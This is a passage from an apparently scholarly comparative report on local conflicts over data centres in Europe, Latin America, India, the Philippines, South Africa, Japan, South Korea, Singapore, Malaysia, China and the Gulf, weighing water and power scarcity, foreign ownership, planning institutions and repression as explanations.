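Some of the campaigns were older. *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* (Turki, 2026) describes opponents protesting in August against a Google site at Kronstorf, Austria. The Act gave such groups a reason to act together, much as opponents of GM crops had been able to press their case in Brussels as well as at home. The Act may also weaken these groups later if national governments can blame the EU for sites they wanted anyway. In YouGov's poll, majorities in Ireland and France opposed the tripling, but neither country's parliament has had to vote on it.

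### What the grid explains and what institutions explain

| Country | Data centres' share of electricity | Who approves a large site | What opponents have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 23% in 2025 | Council, then a national board on appeal | Apple left Athenry; no statutory moratorium |
| Netherlands | 3.3% in 2021 | Municipality, within national size limits | Meta left Zeewolde; a limit on very large sites |
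| Germany | About 4% in 2024 | Municipality | Little from protest; Frankfurt set its own limits |
| United Kingdom | About 2.5% | Council, unless ministers step in | The government gave up its approval at Iver |
| France | About 2% | Mayor, or the state for projects of national interest | Mainly publicity |
| Spain | Small nationally, large in Aragon | Regional government | Mainly publicity about water |
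| Norway | Small | Municipality | Little, with little organised opposition |

Grid strain best explains where officials imposed limits without waiting for mass protest. The think tank Ember estimates that in 2023 data centres used nearly 80% of Dublin's electricity and between 33% and 42% of the electricity in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and London. This concentration is not visible in national figures. Amsterdam paused approvals, Dublin's grid operators stopped offering most new connections, and Frankfurt confined data centres to zones, though land mattered there at least as much as power. In London, a similar load led ministers to promise the industry faster connections. Grid strain gives officials a reason to act, but they still decide whether to restrict data centres or help them connect.

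Institutions better explain which opponents won. Objectors in Athenry and Iver had no more electricity at stake than people in Marseille, but they had courts that could overturn an approval. Zeewolde and Hollands Kroon are a closer comparison because both are Dutch farming areas under the same planning law, but Hollands Kroon hosts hyperscale sites and Zeewolde does not. The Zeewolde proposal came later, when newspapers had already reported the drawbacks of the earlier sites and an election was approaching. Timing and party politics explain that difference better than the grid or the constitution.

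In several countries, power supply and planning rules predict the same level of conflict, so it is hard to separate their effects. France has surplus power and a central government that can take over permits, and either could keep conflict low. Ireland has by far the heaviest data-centre load and a planning system that lets individuals appeal, and either could cause a lot of conflict. Norway provides limited evidence that power supply matters. Its municipalities could refuse sites but seldom do, which suggests that ample power reduces opposition even where there is a local veto. But Norway also has few sites and councils that want the revenue, which could explain why they seldom refuse.

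Following Ireland over time helps more. Its rules on appeals changed little between 2018, when Apple withdrew from a town that had largely wanted its data centre, and 2026, when people marched against data centres in Dublin. Over the same period, data centres' share of electricity use rose from 8% to 23%, so their demand for power is a more likely cause of the opposition than the appeal rules. But household energy prices also rose sharply after 2021, and by 2026 Irish campaigners could copy a successful American movement. Campaigners and ministers still disagree about how much data centres, rather than expensive gas, have raised bills, and the change in Ireland is not enough to settle this.

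## What drives conflict in Chile, Mexico, India, the Philippines and South Africa?

In Chile, Mexico and India, the most common complaint about data centres is about water, whereas European opponents complain mostly about electricity and land. A foreign company usually owns or rents the site in these three countries, so some researchers and campaigners see the disputes as resistance to dependence on American technology firms. A simpler explanation is that people are defending scarce water and land, and would do so no matter who built there.

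Much of the evidence on Chile, Mexico and South Africa comes from a five-month study by Barakat and colleagues, which also covers Peculiar and Zeewolde. The four researchers work at The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology. They surveyed data centre development in general, gathered documents and press reports on five sites, and interviewed residents, campaigners, journalists and researchers. They then looked for common themes.

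The study includes a site with no known opposition, which is rare in this field. However, the five sites differ in size, climate, law and wealth, so comparing them can suggest causes but not isolate them. The researchers found little public information on many sites, especially in Africa and Asia. They also recommend that funders support communities resisting data centres. Some of their figures need checking.

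### Chile

In 2019 Google announced a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of about 90,000 people in the south of Santiago. It was to be twice the size of Google's first Chilean site. The country's last three governments, on both the right and the left, had courted such investment.

Residents at first welcomed Google's project in Chile for its jobs, but changed their minds when they read the company's environmental statement, which projected that the site would use 7.6 million litres of water a day. Chile had been in drought for about a decade, and the authorities had closed the local aquifer to new extraction, so Google bought existing water rights on the private market. It never became clear whether anybody had been using that water. If nobody had, Google's pumping would have added to the strain on the aquifer.

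Sebastián Lehuedé, who studies digital technology and the environment, gives a higher figure of 169 litres a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day. The higher figure may be the maximum pumping rate and the lower one the expected use. Either amount was alarming in a district where residents already faced limits on their water use.

Residents founded Mosacat, a community movement for water and territory. Many members had grown up hearing stories of resistance to the Pinochet dictatorship, and mass protests over inequality were taking place across Chile in late 2019. The group ran market stalls, covered a highway on a Google representative's route with posters, and hired an environmental lawyer. But it requested a formal public consultation one day after the deadline. Lehuedé attributes the group's late use of legal channels to the lack of publicity about the project.

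Mosacat also persuaded the municipality to include a question on the data centre in a local vote. 49% voted against the project and the rest split among several other answers, so Lehuedé's statement that the community voted against it is slightly too strong. The vote was not binding, but the mayor, Arturo Aguirre Gacitúa, who had met Google privately and supported the project, then changed sides. The municipality and Mosacat both challenged the environmental approval.

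Google's staff met Mosacat repeatedly over 18 months, and in 2022 the company agreed to a cooling system that used less water. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval and required the project to take climate change into account. Google now has to submit a new assessment for an air-cooled design. By April 2025 it had built nothing at Cerrillos and was building its second Latin American data centre in Uruguay instead.

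The campaign had less effect on national policy. The government invited Mosacat to help write a national data centre plan in 2024, but the group withdrew because it thought the plan would do too little for the environment or for Chileans. By then, residents of Quilicura, another part of Santiago, had begun a similar campaign against a Microsoft project.

### Mexico

Querétaro, a state of 2.5 million people north-west of Mexico City, has had a worse drought and much less open conflict over data centres. Microsoft uses two there, Ascenty1 (25 MW) and Ascenty2 (31 MW). Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the left-wing president at the time, wanted Mexico to become a leader in cloud computing. The state's conservative governor, Mauricio Kuri, has pursued the same goal, so opponents have had no major party on their side.

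In 2024, during the worst drought of the century in the Mexican state of Querétaro, almost 15% of the state's people lacked a steady supply of drinking water. Indigenous communities were already protesting over water. In 2006 the Maconí people had agreed to let the state take water from their springs in return for better infrastructure, but the state did not build it. In October 2023 they held a ten-day march and sit-in, and the government promised to pay. A 2022 law that gives private companies a role in managing and selling water had made such protests more frequent.

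Opponents have struggled to connect the data centres to the shortage because nobody will say how much water the sites use. State officials told journalists that they had no power to ask. Barakat and colleagues tried to work it out from public records, which list a concession of 25 million litres a year for Microsoft and another of 575 million litres, obtained the same day by a company registered as QVC. They treat the two companies' names as similar and consider it highly likely that Microsoft bought both concessions. But the names share only the ending "S. de R.L. de C.V.", the Mexican legal form for a type of limited company. The national water authority would neither confirm nor deny the link.

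The study also puts Microsoft's 25 million litres at 24% of the municipal water allocated in Querétaro. That would make the total allocation about 104 million litres a year, or 42 litres per person in the state, so the percentage must refer to a much smaller area. Microsoft may still use a lot of water, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

Fear has also discouraged people from investigating. Academics at the state's public university refused to help with lawsuits because they expected retribution. Some journalists asked for as much as $7,500 to cover a community's story. In Colón, the town beside Ascenty2, many surveyed residents did not know what a data centre was.

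In July 2024, Voceras de la Madre Tierra ("Spokeswomen of Mother Earth") asked Mexico's Supreme Court for a right to water in state law, stricter limits on data centres and the release of information about them. The group has avoided holding a march against data centres because it thinks that too few people know enough about them to come and that a small crowd would weaken its case.

The state has since told industry to prioritise treated wastewater, but this did not satisfy the campaigners. Microsoft plans three more data centres there, Google has announced a $1.2 billion investment and Amazon one of $5 billion. Officials had promised 100 direct jobs at each of Microsoft's first two sites, but two years after construction ended, the two sites employed 17 people in total.

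### India

Google is investing $15 billion in its largest data centre project outside the United States, which is under construction around Visakhapatnam, a port of 2.5 million people in Andhra Pradesh. Its main building partner is the group owned by the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani. On its website, the local campaign Stop Dirty Data Centers lists three Google-Adani sites with about 2.5 GW of capacity on 607 acres, along with sites for Meta and two Indian companies, Reliance and ReNew (*Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*).

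Google's data centre project in India is planned for a city that is already short of water. The city receives 410 million litres a day but needs 480 million, and rationing is common, according to AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). Google says it will use air cooling, and the state government says the project will take no water meant for homes or villages. But the state has guaranteed the project water for 20 years.

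The Telugu Desam Party (TDP), which governs the state and is allied with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, has tried to show that there is enough water for everyone. The Pioneer's *TDP urges AP people to thwart conspiracies around data centre projects* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Polavaram river project would give the city 12 TMC (thousand million cubic feet, each about 28 billion litres) and the data centres 3.5 TMC. If these are yearly amounts, as such allocations usually are, the data centres would get about 270 million litres a day, nearly four times the city's present shortfall. The city would get about 930 million litres a day, more than twice what it receives now, so the party is evidently counting water that the city does not yet receive.

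Land is the other grievance. Chandala Sadamma, a farmer, received more than $82,000 for two acres of mango and cashew trees, and told a reporter that the company had taken them "without showing any respect". New Vision's *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026) also reports that land prices in the city have risen by an average of more than 45% since officials announced their plans. Only owners who still have land to sell benefit from that rise. The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026) reports that one lawsuit challenges the state's allotment of 160 acres of temple land to the project.

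The opponents include the citizens' group Green Visakha, the Human Rights Forum, climate groups, the Students' Federation of India and two communist parties. On 6 September 2026 Green Visakha held a People's Convention on AI Data Centres, which called for a moratorium. Activists want it to apply statewide until independent studies of the environmental and social effects are published. Aruna (2026), in *Andhra Pradesh*, reports that the speakers wanted an independent expert committee and said they did not oppose investment or digital infrastructure. One speaker, E.A.S. Sarma, is a former senior official in India's power and finance ministries, so the campaign has an ally who knows how the government works.

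The state has made public protest difficult. Police detained leaders of the Communist Party of India (Marxist) on 27 July as they travelled to meet people who had lost land at Tarluvada, one of the data centre sites. On 9 August, after refusing permission for a march, police objected even to a gathering of about 25 people, according to The News Minute's *HRF condemns Vizag police curbs on campaigns against hyperscale data centres* (2026). Crowd sizes in Visakhapatnam are therefore a poor measure of how many people object.

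Opponents have been able to do more in the courts. The Andhra Pradesh High Court asked the government in August to answer a petition about water, and the Human Rights Forum filed three cases at the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court. In a separate appeal, a former city councillor, Boddu Ganga Rao, is challenging the clearance for the 512 MW site at Adavivaram. The site is 750 metres from a wildlife sanctuary and just uphill from a reservoir that supplies drinking water (Thyagarajan, 2026, *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*). Rao argues that the project therefore needed a stricter review by the national government, but a state-level authority approved it in June.

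None of this had stopped work by October, when excavators were clearing forest and farmland. The TDP says the High Court has allowed construction because it saw no evidence of environmental destruction.

In November two farmers, Alla Saroja and Godla Seshagiri, won ward seats in local elections at Bhogapuram, north of the city, after campaigning as independents against a planned Reliance data centre. Meenakshi and Singaravel (2026), in *From US midterms to AP local body polls*, write that no political party was willing to take up the issue. That is a fair description of the large parties, but communist leaders had been arguing against data centres for months. Indian voters cannot vote directly on a project, as voters did in many American towns, and a ward member has little power over a site that the state government wants.

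Opposition in India extends beyond farming areas and Andhra Pradesh. In Thane, a city next to Mumbai, groups including Wake Up Thanekar have demonstrated several times against Amazon's planned 428 MW data centre.

### The Philippines

The planned AI hub at New Clark City, in Tarlac province north of Manila, would cover 1,600 hectares, more than six times the area of Google's three sites around Visakhapatnam. It is an industrial zone rather than a single data centre, and is part of Pax Silica, an American-led programme to secure supply chains for AI and computer chips. The United States held the land as part of its Clark military base until it left in 1991.

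Activists protested against the hub on 12 June 2026, the Philippines' Independence Day. In August, farmers and communities of the Aeta, an Indigenous people of the region, started a petition to stop it. They fear environmental damage and the loss of ancestral land and farm incomes. Church groups, environmentalists and left-wing organisations have joined them. In September, opponents marched to the Clark Freeport Zone, on the site of the old air base, raising concerns about national sovereignty as well as farming, water and electricity.

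The Aeta had reason to expect trouble because in 2019 the state agency that develops New Clark City told some families to leave within seven days and denied that the land was ancestral. A 1997 law requires Indigenous communities to consent to projects on their ancestral land, which could give the Aeta a veto, but only if the state accepts that the land is theirs. This case fits well with Wright and Boudet's finding in the United States that communities mobilize more readily after an earlier dispute.

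The hub was still being planned in September, so opponents have a chance to stop it before the government has spent much on construction, as Danish opponents of nuclear power did.

### South Africa

Equinix, a Californian company, opened a $160 million data centre called JN1 in Ekurhuleni, next to Johannesburg, in October 2024. Conditions seemed right for a dispute, because the province was short of water and power cuts topped the list of residents' complaints in the city's budget document. South Africa's communications minister, the mayor and the American ambassador attended the opening.

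People in the province were also marching, blocking traffic and confronting officials over water at the time, and in some places they won extra water tanks. Yet Barakat and colleagues found no opposition to JN1 or any other data centre around Johannesburg.

Samantha Ndiwalana, a researcher who spoke to residents and climate activists, gave three reasons why few people opposed JN1. Companies and utilities released little information, and the utilities ignored her requests. The press hardly covered the environmental effects, so many people living near JN1 did not know it was there. Activists who did know had more urgent problems than a building that accounted for a small part of the shortage.

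The last reason deserves more weight than the study gives it. JN1 opened with 4 MW of capacity and will have 20 MW when complete, while the smallest of Google's three sites around Visakhapatnam is to have 512 MW. Even at full load all year, JN1 would use about 1.1% as much electricity as Ekurhuleni consumed in 2011. It is mainly air-cooled, though it also offers water cooling. A fully informed activist might reasonably have focused on leaking pipes and failing power stations instead.

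The lack of complaints could therefore be due to secrecy or to the size of the site, and one case is not enough to tell which. The researchers also searched only in English, so they could have missed complaints in Zulu or Sotho. A better test would be a site of several hundred megawatts in the same province, whose demand for power and water residents would be more likely to notice.

### Scarcity or dependence?

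Lehuedé argues that local groups share an adversary in "a handful of increasingly powerful and rich technology companies", and that uniting against it may be the key to making technology more democratic. Barakat and colleagues use the term "carbon colonialism" for rich countries moving the emissions of their digital services to poorer ones. Some residents make a similar argument. People in Cerrillos did not want their district to become a warehouse for richer countries' data, and Gutta Rohith, a campaigner in Visakhapatnam, asked why American companies did not build on their own coast.

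If dependence on foreign firms caused these conflicts, sites owned by domestic companies should draw less opposition. If scarcity caused them, opposition should be strongest where resources are scarcest, and should weaken when a company agrees to use less of them. The table compares the cases on these points.

| Site | Developer | Shortage or threatened loss | Organised opposition | Latest reported position |
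|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerrillos, Chile | Google | Drought and a closed aquifer | Strong, with the mayor's support from 2019 or soon after | Not built; new assessment required |
| Querétaro, Mexico | Ascenty, for Microsoft | Severe drought | Strong over water, weak over data centres | Built, with more planned |
| Visakhapatnam, India | Google and Adani | City water supply about 15% short; farmland | Strong, including left parties | Under construction, with court cases |
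| Bhogapuram, India | Reliance, an Indian company | 855 acres of land | Two farmers elected as opponents | Planned |
| New Clark City, Philippines | American-led programme | Farms and ancestral land | Farmers, Aeta, churches and left groups | Planned |
| Ekurhuleni, South Africa | Equinix | Water and power cuts | None found | Open since 2024 |

Bhogapuram is the most direct evidence against the dependence theory, since farmers there fought a project by Reliance, an Indian company, hard enough to win seats. The evidence is imperfect because Reliance has Canadian and American partners in another data centre project in the area. The campaign against Google has also been larger, but Google's sites are closer to the city, and one is next to a reservoir.

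Cerrillos also supports the scarcity explanation. Residents knew that Google was American when they welcomed the project, and turned against it only after seeing the water figures. Mosacat demanded that the national plan require data centres to use no water for cooling, run on renewable energy, publish key data and compensate communities. Google could in principle meet all of these demands without giving up ownership.

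The scarce resource can also be land, which is harder for a company to give back than a cooling system is to change. Google's promise of air cooling answered the main complaint in Cerrillos but did not end the campaign in Visakhapatnam, where opponents are also defending farms, forest and a reservoir's catchment.

The Philippines fits the dependence theory best. Activists held their protest on Independence Day, and the project is part of a foreign government's strategy as well as involving private firms. But the farmers and the Aeta would also lose their land if a Philippine company built the hub. They and the activists seem to have joined forces for partly different reasons.

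Foreign ownership seems to matter mainly because it makes a shortage look unfair. Residents who might accept rationing to supply a local hospital are less willing to accept it for a company whose customers and shareholders live elsewhere. A famous company is also an easier target, as in Visakhapatnam, where protesters have painted handcuffs on Google's logo.

Governments appeal to national pride and sovereignty to win support for data centres, just as opponents do to resist them. India produces nearly a fifth of the world's digital data but has only about 3% of global data centre capacity, so its leaders can present Google's investment as a way to catch up.

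Neither theory explains why there was little conflict in Ekurhuleni, which had scarce water and power, a foreign-owned data centre and a population ready to protest. Querétaro had nearly the same conditions, but only a small campaign against data centres. People in both places lacked the information to blame a particular data centre for their shortages. In Chile, by contrast, the environmental agency published the expected water use of Google's data centre before construction, and residents organised around that figure.

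The national governments of all five countries have courted this investment, so opponents have had to look for allies at lower levels of government. Barakat (2025), in *Learnings from Five Cases of Data Center Development and Defiance*, notes that campaigners have made progress by pressuring local officials and utilities. That worked in Cerrillos, where the mayor changed sides and a court could overturn the approval. It is harder in Andhra Pradesh, where the state government recruits the companies, allots the land and controls the police, who decide who may march.

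## How much conflict is there in China, the Gulf states, Singapore, Japan and South Korea?

Residents of several cities in Japan and South Korea organised against data centres in 2026, so the two countries no longer fit the reputation this group has for building them without much public argument. Singapore has had little open conflict, but its government stopped new data centres for about three years and developers took projects to Malaysia, where residents protested. China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have almost no open conflict on record. Their governments restrict protest and the press, so it is hard to tell how much opposition exists.

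### Japan

About 60% of Japan's data centres are in and around Tokyo, where some 37 million people live, and developers have been building them ever closer to homes. In Kashiwa, north-east of the city, the Hong Kong asset manager PAG owns two 31-metre-tall data centres on a field where neighbours used to play ball games. AsiaOne's *Japan's data centre boom faces growing revolt from urban residents* (2026) reports that tests of their backup generators totalled about 110 hours over two months. Susumu Goto, a retired mechanic who lives opposite, asked the city to press the developer to bury its fuel tanks nearer the middle of the site, without success. PAG says it meets residents every month and has put up sound barriers.

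In Tokyo's Koto ward, the Singaporean firm Empyrion Digital plans a 51-metre data centre 3.7 metres from a block of flats. The centre would store 1.2 million litres of heavy oil underground in an area prone to floods and earthquakes. Residents have petitioned Tokyo's metropolitan assembly for binding rules on noise, heat, fuel and location.

Residents of Inzai, near Narita airport, are suing the city and Japan ERI, a company that the government authorises to certify buildings, for permitting a 32 MW data centre as an office. Britain's Colt Data Centre Services began building it in 2026, 11 metres from the residents' flats. Zoning would have barred a factory or warehouse from the plot. Developers across Japan have used the office category for data centres, so a win for the residents could affect many other sites.

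Residents have also objected in Hino, on the edge of Tokyo (Japan Today's *Opposition to data centers grows in cramped urban Japan*), and in Minoh, near Osaka, where they asked the city to examine a project's low-frequency noise and the sunlight it would block (News On Japan's *Osaka Residents Voice Fears Over Massive Data Center*). Some of these groups now work together. In October, residents' associations from several parts of the Tokyo area met to compare experiences, and people from three neighbourhoods decided to petition their ward assembly, according to Qing Gui's *日本居民抗议“数据中心开到家门口”* (2026) in China's *Global Times*.

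Japan's national government expects to finish an action plan by the end of 2026, partly to head off disputes. Tokyo, several other local governments and the industry association have already published guidelines. Opponents have therefore gained national attention, but no binding limit on where developers build. The national parties have shown little sign so far of taking opposite sides.

### South Korea

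South Korean opposition has spread from satellite cities such as Goyang and Gimpo to Seoul itself. In the first half of 2026, developers applied to build two data centres close together in Doksan-dong, a neighbourhood in the south-west of the capital. Kim (2026), in *내 집 옆 전자파 공포* for the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, reported that residents had formed an emergency committee and begun rallying every Sunday to demand that the developers drop both projects. The headline contrasts residents' fear of electromagnetic fields with the reply that they worry too much about a "mini" data centre. When Seo and Shim (2026) visited in November for *독산동만 데이터센터 몰아넣나*, a tower crane stood beside the flats. The complaint in their headline is that developers were cramming data centres into Doksan-dong alone.

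People in Doksan-dong rally every week against buildings that other people call "mini", so small size does not by itself keep neighbours quiet. Size therefore may not fully explain why JN1, the South African data centre that opened with 4 MW, met no known opposition. Distance from homes and the type of complaint probably matter more, since people can fear a power cable without knowing how much electricity it carries.

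In October 2026 the dispute reached the National Assembly's annual audit of the government. Edaily's *AI 데이터센터 곳곳서 주민 반발* (2026) names a Seoul environmental group and neighbourhood groups from Doksan-dong and Gwacheon, a city just south of Seoul. Officials replied that they were drafting guidelines on coexistence with local communities, which would also cover small data centres.

The South Korean government's plans give opponents more to object to. The country had at least 325 data centres in 2024, totalling just over 2 GW, or an average of about 6 MW each. Son (2026), in *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?*, questions the demand for three "mega" projects and a ninefold expansion by 2035, and expects them to cause conflict. Hankyoreh 21's *데이터센터가 많다고 AI 강국이 아니다* (2026) argues that foreign technology firms will benefit while South Korea is left with power and groundwater shortages, noise and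 vibration. Campaigners in Chile and India have made much the same argument.

Disputes in Japan and South Korea are still mostly about particular buildings, but they are no longer purely local. People in both countries could petition, sue and march, and officials in both responded by advising developers.

### Singapore's pause

Singapore went further than either country, without a protest movement. The government temporarily stopped releasing state land for data centres and halted development on state land it had already released. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*, an answer to a parliamentary question, gives the growth in data centres as the reason. In five years officials had approved 14 centres with 768 MW of computing capacity on industrial state land, compared with 12 centres and 307 MW in the five years before. The government told the industry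 about the pause in 2019. Officials first imposed it "implicitly", behind closed doors, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore issues data centre construction moratorium*.

The state owns most of Singapore's land, so it could pause new data centres as a landlord, without a new law, a council vote or a public hearing. A researcher who counted only published bans would probably have missed the pause at the time. Accounts even differ on its length: Computer Weekly calls it a two-year moratorium, while the Ministry of Communications and Information's *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024) refers to a three-year pause.

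Singapore's infocomm regulator gave land, water, energy and carbon emissions as the reasons for managing data centre growth. Ministers lifted the country's data centre moratorium in January 2022 but attached efficiency conditions and promised to be more selective, as Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions* reports. More than 70 data centres were operating by then, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022).

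Singapore allows protests without a police permit only at one corner of a park, so the lack of demonstrations does not prove that people were content. Questions in parliament are better evidence. Louis Chua and He Ting Ru, both from the opposition Workers' Party, asked ministers in 2022 and 2024 about data centres' capacity, their use of resources and what engineers had achieved during the pause. Neither question mentioned noise, bills or unhappy neighbours, though an opposition politician would have had good reason to raise them.

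Officials most likely restricted data centres because they manage the land and power supply themselves and could see both running short. Grid operators in Dublin acted for a similar reason. Counts of moratoria therefore measure official concern as well as public opposition. Ministers could also end the pause as quietly as they had begun it, because no movement was defending it.

### Where the demand went

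Developers moved many projects to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from the Singaporean pause at $35 billion. Johor had about 10 MW of data centres five years ago and 1,110 MW in operation by November 2026, which made it the third-largest market in Asia-Pacific after Tokyo and Singapore (AsiaOne, *Johor's data centre surge unsettles Iskandar Puteri residents*, 2026). The researcher James Chai gives a total of 2.1 GW, which probably includes sites that are not yet running.

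Johor's officials also imposed restrictions before anybody protested. In November 2024 they rejected nearly 30% of applications over weak plans to save water and power. A year later they announced a ban on two types of data centre that could need up to 50 million litres of water a day.

Malaysia's first data centre protest took place on 7 February 2026. More than 50 people gathered outside a construction site in the Gelang Patah district, saying they represented nearly 1,000 residents of four housing estates (South China Morning Post's *Malaysia's data centre boom faces backlash*). They wanted an end to the dust and compensation for any harm to their health, and they worried about their water supply. Beijing-based ZData owned the site, and Japan's NTT Data had bought the land beside it.

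The state's earlier restrictions did little for these residents, because officials had focused on water and power while people were complaining about dust, noise and not being consulted. *Residents in Malaysia's Johor choke on dust, noise* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that state guidelines required a buffer of only 50 metres between a data centre and the nearest housing estate. In another village, Amnah Jemat, a retired factory worker, had thought the construction near her home was for a shopping centre. Local authorities ordered the developer, ZData, to stop work for 14 days in August 2025 for breaching construction rules, and held three public meetings. ZData said the dust was very unlikely to have come from its development.

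Pandak Ahmad, the local member of the state assembly, admitted in March that the government should have consulted residents first (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Lesson’ for Malaysia’s Johor*). He also said that the approvals had already gone through, so representatives could only try to limit the dust and flooding.

The complaint about water is harder to judge. The state has approved about 21.3 million litres a day for its 19 operating data centres, or 1.05% of the treated water it produces, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). Officials deny that data centres lowered the state's reservoirs, and they are probably right given how small that share is. But JLL, a property consultancy, expects capacity to reach 7,000 MW. If water use rose in proportion, data centres would need about 134 million litres a day, or 6.6% of present production. New cooling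 systems should keep actual use below that, though any use would matter more in a drought.

Parties and campaign groups have since taken up the issue. Before a state election, the Malaysian civil society group Aliran asked in *Johor polls* (2026) whether voters should be asking harder questions about data centres. In Selangor, Malaysia's richest and most populous state, the opposition Socialist Party attacked a 1.75 billion ringgit project for putting companies before communities, and residents objected to a three-storey data centre planned for Petaling Jaya (The Star's *Outcry over PJ data centre plan* (2026)). On 27 November Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, promised that the state would not sacrifice people's wellbeing to attract investment (The Star's *Johor won't sacrifice people's wellbeing for data centre investments* (2026)).

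On the Indonesian island of Batam, just south of Singapore, dozens of people protested outside the Nongsa Digital Park after their taps ran dry. The Straits Times' *Can't cook or shower* (2026) quotes a tradesman, Juniardi Adinda Sembiring Gurukinayan, who said people had at first thanked God that industry was coming. The mayor blamed the weather, and the water company said a drought had drained the Nongsa reservoir and an electrical fault had made things worse. An industry source said the park used a different reservoir. The park may therefore not have caused the shortage, but authorities still told developers to build desalination plants for their cooling water.

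Batam shows that a genuine welcome may not last. Before the outages, the lack of protest would have looked like contentment to a visiting researcher, and to some extent it was.

### China

China's government decides where much of the country's computing goes. In February 2022 it launched a national programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", with eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Four of the hubs are in the poorer, less crowded inland regions of Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have cheaper land and power. The programme sends them storage and other work that does not need an instant response, and keeps clusters in the richer east for tasks that do.

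China lacks several causes of conflict found elsewhere. Many of the data centres in western China are far from large housing estates. Data centres use only about 1% of the country's electricity, and the government sets household electricity prices, so a new site doesn't visibly raise anyone's bill. Local governments can take rural land for development, and developers don't need to win over an elected council that residents could vote out.

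Chinese people have protested against other facilities. Large crowds marched against a chemical plant in Xiamen in 2007, a uranium-processing plant in Jiangmen in 2013 and a possible nuclear-fuel reprocessing site in Lianyungang in 2016. Officials moved the first project, cancelled the second and suspended the third. All three were in the prosperous east, near many homes, and people feared for their health. Data centres in Gansu have few homes nearby and do not frighten people in the same way.

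*The Determinants of Anti-Government Protests in Asia* (2019) counts 1,212 peaceful protests in 25 Asian states between 1990 and 2016. China had 191, the second-highest total, while South Korea had 49 and Laos none. But South Korea had about seven times as many protests per person as China. The count includes only gatherings of at least 100 people against a government, so it would leave out the first protest in Johor and probably most complaints about noise from a single building.

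Chinese residents who object to a noisy building are more likely to call a city hotline or write to a local official than to march. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors let many criticisms of the government stand but deleted posts that might bring people together. Censors could therefore leave up a complaint about a noisy building but would delete a call to gather outside it, and international protest databases would record neither.

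Qing Gui's article in the state-run *Global Times* described at some length Japanese residents' complaints about the noise, heat and height of data centres, and mentioned that public opposition had halted projects in the United States. Chinese editors are evidently free to report such complaints in other countries. The article doesn't discuss data centres in China, so it isn't evidence of whether people there are content.

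Officials in China have also restricted computing without visible public pressure. In 2021, Inner Mongolia closed its cryptocurrency mines after missing its energy targets. As in Singapore, officials were managing a shortage.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In the Gulf, the people who want data centres also control most of what a site needs. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the company behind a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. State companies supply most of the electricity and water, and rulers allot the land. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia allows political parties, so no opposition party can take up a complaint.

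Many people may have little to complain about. The Abu Dhabi campus is on desert land, and the state subsidises citizens' electricity and water. About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, who cannot vote and have less reason to fight over a landscape they expect to leave.

But people in both countries know that protest is dangerous. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 57 Bangladeshis to prison, three of them for life, for demonstrating in the Emirates against the government of Bangladesh. The Emirati president pardoned them that September. In Saudi Arabia, members of the Huwaitat tribe resisted eviction from land for Neom, a new city on the Red Sea. Security forces killed one of them, Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, in April 2020, days after he posted videos refusing to leave. The authorities said he had fired first. In 2025 a Saudi company, DataVolt, agreed to build a 1.5 GW data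 centre in Neom, and the evictions are one obvious reason people might not protest against it.

A Gulf tradition of deference doesn't explain the quiet either. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *Protests* that Bahrain, a small monarchy next to Saudi Arabia, had more protests relative to other news events between 1980 and 2020 than any other country. When Bahrain's uprising broke out in 2011, Saudi Arabia and the UAE sent forces to support the king.

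### What silence can mean

An absence of recorded protest can have four explanations. People may have few grievances, they may value a site's benefits, they may be afraid to object, or they may have objected without anyone outside noticing. Researchers could look for different evidence for each explanation.

| Explanation | What a researcher should also find | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Few grievances | Few complaints even through safe channels, such as hotlines, and sites far from homes | Western China, Abu Dhabi's desert campus |
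| Visible benefits | Open support, which fades if jobs fail to appear or the water runs short | Batam before the outages |
| Repression | Private complaints but no gatherings, and arrests after protests on other subjects | Saudi Arabia, the UAE, partly China |
| Missing data | Disputes in local-language news, court files or petitions that databases lack | South Korea |

Repression does not necessarily end all protest. Cantoni and colleagues analysed 1.2 million protests in news reports from 218 countries. After 2011, about 13 in every 1,000 recorded events in autocracies and weak democracies were protests, compared with 10 in mature democracies. They used shares because the amount of news coverage varies between countries and over time. The autocracies and weak democracies include countries as different as Tunisia and Saudi Arabia, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Protest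 in this group also faded faster in the week after a movement's peak, which is consistent with governments cracking down.

This suggests that protests that begin and then stop abruptly may be a sign of repression. A complete absence of protest is harder to interpret, because effective deterrence can prevent protests from starting. *The Determinants of Anti-Government Protests in Asia* found that a state's capacity for repression reduced protest, while city living, communications technology and protests in neighbouring countries increased it. Moving data centres to thinly populated provinces should therefore reduce protest even if the people living there dislike them just as much. The finding about neighbouring countries also suggests there will be more disputes around Johor and Batam.

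Comparing sites within one country could separate some of the explanations. If residents near China's eastern clusters often complained to hotlines about noise while people near the western ones seldom did, distance from homes would be a good explanation for the low level of conflict in the west. If complaints were rare in both places, researchers would have to check whether censors had removed them or whether cooling equipment bothered people less than it does in Tokyo.

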